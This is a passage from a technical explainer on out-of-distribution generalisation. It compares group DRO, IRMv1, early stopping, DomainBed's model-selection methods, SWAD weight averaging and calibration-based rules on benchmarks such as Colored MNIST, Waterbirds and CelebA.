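The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. Early stopping cut training from 300 passes through the data to one for Waterbirds, from 50 to one for CelebA, and from 20 to three for MultiNLI.

| Dataset and method | Full training | Strong weight decay | Stopped early |
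|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, ERM | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

After full training, every model fitted at least 99% of the examples in its worst training group. Group DRO then had almost no losses left to compare, and on two of the three datasets it did about as well as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues say this of all three, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead. Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 9 to 47 points. Strong weight decay worked nearly as well on images but didn't help on MultiNLI. Starting from a pretrained network evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

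Early stopping worked very badly for ERM on the image tasks. After one pass through Waterbirds, about 38 updates, the network correctly classified just 7% of the waterbirds on land in its training data, even though its average test accuracy was 93.8%. It had learned the background first, and longer training helped by forcing it to fit the exceptions. So stopping early is useful only if the objective already discourages the model from using the spurious feature.

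Group DRO also uses more information than an invariance penalty. Its groups identify which images have a misleading background, whereas an environment mixes misleading and helpful images. On Colored MNIST, minimising the loss of the worse environment would still favour colour over shape, because colour gives a loss of 0.50 there and shape gives 0.56.

Lin and colleagues tried early stopping with IRMv1 itself, on 10,000 Colored MNIST images.

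| Method | Weight decay | Stopped early | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | no | 86.4 | 35.6 |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | yes | 84.2 | 41.9 |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | no | 65.3 | 49.8 |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | yes | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | no | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 0.001 | no | 66.7 | 66.4 |

Early stopping gained six points at the usual weight decay and one point at the stronger setting. But the stopped run at the usual weight decay reached 84.2%, well above the 75% possible from shape alone, so it still relied on colour, had already memorised many labels, or both. The comparison lists early stopping only as on or off, and stopping earlier might have worked better.

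The start of memorisation is fairly easy to detect, because training accuracy rises above accuracy on held-out data from the same environments. This gap is a reasonable warning that the penalty is about to lose its effect. However, the gap opens in the same way whether the network learned shape or colour first, so it can't be used to decide whether to keep the model saved just before that point.

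## How can a stopping point be chosen without data from the test environment?

Choosing a stopping point without test data requires an assumption about how the test environment differs from the training ones. The accuracy threshold of Ahuja and colleagues, for instance, depends on the spurious feature being more predictive than the invariant one in training. General-purpose rules avoid that assumption but depend on others, and on Colored MNIST the most common of these rules select the model that relies on colour.

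### The three selection methods in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a shared set of datasets and code for comparing methods that aim to work in new environments. It offers three ways to choose a model:

1. *Training-environment validation* pools held-out data from all the training environments and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that test data will resemble training data.
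2. *Leaving one environment out* trains one model per training environment, each time omitting a different environment, and scores each model on the one it missed. The settings with the best average score win, and a final run uses them on all the training environments. This assumes that training and test environments are draws from one common pool.
3. *Test-environment validation*, or the oracle, uses labelled data from the test environment. To limit the advantage, every run has the same fixed length and only its last model counts, so there is no early stopping.

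Only the first method can compare models saved at different steps of a single training run. Leaving one environment out can choose a number of training steps, but the final model comes from a new run, and nobody has tested that model in an environment it wasn't trained on.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the oracle to show how much better selection could be, but they don't regard it as a valid way to benchmark. In the published 2021 version, they add that they tried allowing only a small amount of test data, but the results varied too much.

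They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST from the paper's first version (July 2020). The column headings show how often colour disagrees with the label in the test environment. The other two environments supply the training data.

| Selection | Method | 10% | 20% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
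| Training-environment validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 |
| Training-environment validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Leaving one out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 |
| Leaving one out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The last column shows the usual Colored MNIST task. With oracle selection, IRM beats ERM by 35 points. With either of the other two selection methods, IRM and ERM both score 10%, the same as a classifier that predicts from colour alone. The random search had evidently found IRM settings that mostly ignored colour, but neither of the methods that work without test data selected them.

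*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* suggests that DomainBed's results for many methods may be too low for this reason. That is a fair claim about what the methods can do, but someone without test data would have ended up with the 10% model, so the low figure is the one that matters to them.

Selection isn't the whole explanation for IRM's weak results in DomainBed, though. In the published version, IRM's average accuracy over all seven datasets was below ERM's under all three selection methods, including the oracle, where IRM averaged 66.9% and ERM 68.7%.

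### What leaving one environment out can reveal

Leave-one-environment-out validation scores each model in an environment it hasn't seen, which seems like the right test for invariance. But with two training environments, each model trains on only one.

The invariance penalties are ineffective when only one environment is used for training. V-REx penalises the variance of the risks, which is zero when there is only one risk. IRMv1's penalty can still be nonzero, but a colour-based model can reduce it to zero by predicting the correct label probability for each colour in that environment. The procedure therefore doesn't test whether the method can find an invariant feature by comparing environments.

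In the usual task, a model trained where colour is wrong 10% of the time scores 80% in the other environment by following colour. A model trained where colour is wrong 20% of the time scores 90%, so the average is 85%. If some settings did produce shape-based models, those models would average 75%. Leave-one-environment-out validation therefore scores colour-based models ten points higher than shape-based ones, the same gap as in ordinary validation.

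The results are stranger when one of the two training environments has reversed colours. Suppose colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the first training environment and 90% of the time in the second. A colour-based model trained on the first scores 10% on the second. A model trained on the second learns to read colours backwards and scores 20% on the first. The average is 15%, much worse than the score from settings under which the network learns nothing and guesses.

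This probably explains the scores between 46% and 50% in the table. Ordinary validation reached about 73% on the same tasks, because colour is nearly useless in the pooled data and the network has to use shape. The low average on these tasks does show that colour is unreliable, but the procedure can only choose among settings, and it chose ones under which the network barely learns.

A third training environment would help if it differed enough from the others. If all three environments were available for training and a fourth was the target, each model would train on two environments and be validated on the third, so the penalties would work. Shape-based models would score 75% in each left-out environment. ERM would score about 75% in two of them but 10% in the one with reversed colours, for an average of 53%. Leave-one-environment-out validation would therefore select the shape-based models,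 because one of the training environments already contains the kind of reversal that model selection is meant to protect against.

### When better held-out accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

Several large studies of image and text models found that accuracy on familiar data and OOD accuracy usually rise together, and one of them reported no trade-off at all. If that were always so, held-out accuracy would be a safe guide. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that it isn't. ("ID" stands for in-distribution, meaning data like the training data.)

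Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. They used ten new seeds for each combination of network and number of passes, which gave 1,000 models.

For nearly every starting network, more training passes were associated with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. These models covered only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. Training additional models with an extra term that pushes them to rely on different features widened the range and made the pattern obvious. The two accuracies rose together when in-distribution accuracy was low, but beyond some point OOD accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy kept rising.

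Teney and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could miss this trade-off. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all the starting networks on one plot, the pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. A study that trains every model for the same number of passes can't reveal a trade-off that develops during training.

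They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets. For Waterbirds and a dataset of arXiv papers, they marked the point in each run with the best in-distribution accuracy and the point with the best OOD accuracy, and described a clear trade-off between them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the plots of all the models, because each point was selected for having the highest accuracy on one measure, so even random fluctuations would produce an apparent trade-off.

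A linear example shows why the two measures can first agree and then diverge. Let $y = x_1 + \varepsilon_1$, where the noise has variance 1, and let $x_2 = y + \alpha\varepsilon_2$ be an effect of the label, again with noise of variance 1. In training $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, and at test $\alpha^2 = 9$. A model that predicts $x_1 + b(x_2 - x_1)$ has mean squared error

$$(1-b)^2 + \alpha^2 b^2.$$

| Weight $b$ on the spurious part | Training error | Test error |
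|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 5.80 |

As training raises $b$ from 0 to 0.8, the training error falls all the way. The test error improves a little until $b = 0.1$ and then gets much worse. Held-out data from training would say to continue until 0.8. (Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for adding a spurious feature to a linear model. It requires weights learned from the training distribution, because a model refitted to the test distribution could never do worse with an extra feature.)

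It remains unclear how common this is, and Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate. They cite later studies that tried more settings or looked at subgroups and also found relationships more varied than a positive linear one. In a more recent case, the 2026 text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, held-out accuracy ranked ERM and IRMv1 in the wrong order in all nine tasks, although the spurious features were artificial.

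In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma plot in-distribution and OOD accuracy at each training step of an IRMv1 run on Colored MNIST. In this extreme case, the two curves are approximately mirror images around 50%, so when one rises, the other falls by about the same amount.

Those curves suggest that the model hardly used shape at any step. If a model's predictions depend only on colour, its training and test accuracy must add up to between 95% and 105%, regardless of how often its predictions follow the colour. A shape-based model's accuracies would add up to 150%, and the original IRMv1 accuracies of 70.8% and 66.9% add up to about 138%. No stopping rule could select a good model from a run with mirrored curves, because the run never produces one.

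*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps validation on the training environments because it leaks no test information, but doubts that it is the best way to choose a model. The paper also notes that selecting by the worst group's accuracy works better than selecting by the average, but requires group labels. It therefore counts worst-group selection as a kind of oracle when a method claims not to need those labels.

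### An optimiser setting that looks best on the wrong data

The same conflict affects how a model is trained, as well as when training stops. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative*, vary one number in the Adam optimiser. Adam changes each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\hat{m}_i\,(\hat{v}_i + \epsilon)^{-p},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat{v}_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Standard Adam has $p = 0.5$, which gives relatively large steps to weights whose gradients are usually small. With $p = 0$ that adjustment disappears, and a negative $p$ shrinks those steps instead.

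The model is a linear classifier with stable features, spurious features, a few weak dense features and 3,000 noise features. Four environments share the same labels and differ only in the correlation between the spurious features and the label, which is 0.9, 0.5, 0 or −0.5. Each run trains in one environment and keeps the saved model with the lowest validation loss there. Combining 21 exponents, five learning rates and four environments gives 420 runs.

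Zhang and Liu then ask which exponent looks best on three criteria: validation loss in the training environment, average accuracy in the other three environments, and accuracy in the worst of all four. The last two need test data, so they serve only for analysis. This is the row for training where the correlation is −0.5, at a learning rate of 0.01:

| Best $p$ by validation loss | Best $p$ by average accuracy | Best $p$ by worst accuracy | Average accuracy at its best $p$ | Worst accuracy at its best $p$ |
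|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.45 | 92.54% | 88.90% |

At this learning rate, selecting by validation loss gave a positive exponent in all four training environments, while selecting by either of the other two criteria gave a negative one. A possible reason is that a negative exponent shrinks the spurious weights relative to the stable ones. For the environment in the table, moving from $p = 0$ to −0.30 lowered the ratio of the typical spurious weight to the typical stable weight from 0.447 to 0.368.

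Choosing by validation loss lowered worst-environment accuracy moderately. When both the exponent and the learning rate were chosen this way, the model trained at −0.5 scored 84.97% in its worst environment, about four points below the figure in the table. For the other three training environments, the drop was between 0.3 and 2.2 points. These drops are far smaller than on Colored MNIST, probably because the stable features here agree with the label whenever they are active, so using them helps the model fit the training data.

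The study used one random seed. It also provides little evidence about when to stop training, because validation loss was lowest after the fiftieth and last pass through the data in 92% of the runs. The rule for choosing among saved models therefore almost always chose the final one. Zhang and Liu propose looking for a warning sign that needs only training data, such as the stability of the gradients or the model's sensitivity to small changes in its features, but they don't test one.

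### Averaging over many steps

If OOD accuracy changes from step to step, choosing a single step is partly a matter of luck. Weight averaging avoids the choice by averaging the model's parameters over a stretch of training. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average over every step in a window that they find from the validation loss in the training environments:

1. The window opens at the first step whose validation loss is no higher than at any of the next few steps.
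2. It closes at the first step from which the loss stays above a fixed multiple of its opening value for several steps in a row.
3. The final model is the plain average of the parameters at all steps in the window.

Suppose the validation losses are 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.47, 0.46, 0.48, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.65. If both checks cover three steps and the multiple is 1.3, the window opens at the third step, where the loss is 0.45, and the limit is 0.585. The window closes at the seventh step because the last three losses exceed that limit.

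SWAD averages model weights during training to find a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss. Cha and colleagues argue that ERM tends to stop at the edge of such a region, where a shift in the data can raise the loss sharply, and that the averaged weights lie nearer the centre. Across five image benchmarks, SWAD raised average OOD accuracy from ERM's 63.3% to 66.9%, with gains ranging from 1.6 points on VLCS to 5.6 on DomainNet.

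These are substantial gains for a method that needs no environment labels. But in PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model that recognises dogs better in three styles will often recognise them better in the fourth, so validation loss is a reasonable guide for choosing the window. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour has a lower held-out loss than one that uses shape (0.42 against 0.56), so the window would tend to fall in the part of the run where the model relies on colour.

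The theory behind SWAD does not cover Colored MNIST, because it assumes that a single labelling function gives the correct label in all environments. On Colored MNIST, the same image can have different label probabilities in different environments. With plenty of data and a flat minimum, the theory's bound on a model's test error is roughly its training error plus half the average divergence between training and test images. For a colour-based model, this gives 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525, which is well below the model's actual test error of 0.90.

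Averaging can also produce a bad model when a run oscillates between good and bad ones. In a linear model, for example, shape might contribute 1.10 to the score while colour's contribution alternates between 0.2 and 2.4. When the two disagree, every second saved model follows shape, but the averaged model follows colour because it gives colour a weight of 1.3.

### Calibration as a signal

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the images to which it gives a label with 80% confidence, 80% should have that label. For a two-class model with output $f(X)$, calibration in every environment $e$ means

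$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid f(X^e) = \alpha] = \alpha \quad \text{for every probability } \alpha.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the environment. So if a model is calibrated in every environment, its predictions have the same relation to the label in all of them, which is the kind of invariance IRM is designed to find. For this reason, CLOvE (Wald et al., 2021) trains models to be calibrated in several environments at once.

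The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of examples in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. A model can also be invariant without being calibrated, for example if it is overconfident by ten points in every environment. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore measure how much the ECE varies between environments, and treat a small variance as a sign of invariance.

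That measure fails if one has only the two training environments of Colored MNIST. A colour-based model that assigns 85% probability to the label indicated by the colour is five points overconfident in one environment and five points underconfident in the other. The ECE ignores the sign of the error, so it is 0.05 in both environments and its variance is zero. The variance is also zero for any model calibrated on the pooled data of two equally large environments, because the errors in each bin cancel exactly. Yoshida and Naganuma assume that models are overconfident in every environment, and their variance includes the test environment, where the colour-based model's ECE would be 0.75.

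The level of the expected calibration error (ECE) is more useful here than its variance. A shape-based model has an ECE of zero in both training environments, which no colour-based model can achieve because colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

In one set of Colored MNIST experiments, IRMv1, Bayesian IRM and two other variants had similar calibration in training and at test. ERM and the ensemble game were usually much worse calibrated at test, and the game's results were unstable. Raising IRMv1's penalty weight improved its calibration at test.

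They also compared the methods on Rotated MNIST, where the environments differ in the angle of the digits, and on PACS and VLCS, where the environments differ in image style or source. The table gives averages over the three datasets. IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the learned features to IRMv1, and PAIR balances the ordinary loss against the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties.

| Method | OOD accuracy | Variance of ECE |
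|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.35 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.07 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 9.36 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 20.16 |
| Ensemble game | 76.7 | 9.22 |
| PAIR | 75.5 | 16.95 |

IRMv1 had the highest accuracy but the least consistent calibration, so the best model can depend on which measure is used. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that IB-IRM is the most consistent. The ensemble game tied with it on this measure of consistency, but IB-IRM did slightly better on two related measures.

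On these three datasets, they stopped training when validation accuracy, rather than calibration, reached a threshold. They chose the thresholds to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible, which is sensible for comparing calibration at equal accuracy but requires test data.

### Which model would each rule keep?

Suppose a Colored MNIST run saves three models. The first guesses, assigning each label a probability of 50%. The second assigns 75% to the label indicated by the digit's shape, and the third assigns 85% to the label indicated by its colour. The table shows each model's score under each rule, calculated exactly for unlimited held-out data. For the leave-one-out rule, the scores are for settings that lead to each kind of model.

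| Rule | Guessing | Shape | Colour | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average held-out accuracy | 50% | 75% | 85% | Colour |
| Accuracy in the worse training environment | 50% | 75% | 80% | Colour |
| Leaving one out | 50% | 75% | 85% | Colour |
| Variance of ECE between training environments | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Highest ECE in a training environment | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Guessing or shape |
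| Held-out loss plus IRMv1 penalty, weight 100 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.17 | Shape |
| Test accuracy | 50% | 75% | 10% | Shape |

A model that predicts from shape and a model that guesses can both have a low expected calibration error (ECE), but the one that uses shape is more accurate. A rule that discards models with an ECE above, say, 0.02 in either training environment and then keeps the most accurate of the rest would therefore choose the model that uses shape.

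The penalised loss measures both fit and invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an earlier proposal to select models by the loss that the method trains on, which often includes its penalty. The colour-based model has an average loss of 0.42 and an average IRMv1 penalty of 0.0075, so the shape-based model has the lower penalised loss once the penalty weight exceeds about 19.

Very large weights cause a different error. Squaring a gradient from a finite sample overstates the penalty, as described earlier for small batches. With 5,000 held-out images per environment, the shape-based model's penalty would average about 0.000045 instead of zero. Above a weight of roughly 2,900, the weighted penalty exceeds the model's advantage over guessing, so the rule would tend to keep the model that guesses. The original weight of 91,257 is far above that threshold. The selection weight therefore needs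 to be smaller than some of the weights used in training, and it has to be the same for all the models being compared.

Held-out data matter because memorising the training labels lowers the penalty only on the training images. If a network has memorised those labels but gives the label that matches the colour a score of 10 on new images, its training penalty is almost zero. Its penalty on held-out data is about 4 in one environment and 1 in the other.

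These two rules reject colour only because its reliability differs between the training environments. Without that difference, nothing in the training data would show that colour is unstable. The rules can also wrongly reject shape. If one environment had noisier labels, shape would be less reliable there, and both rules would penalise the shape-based model for the difference.
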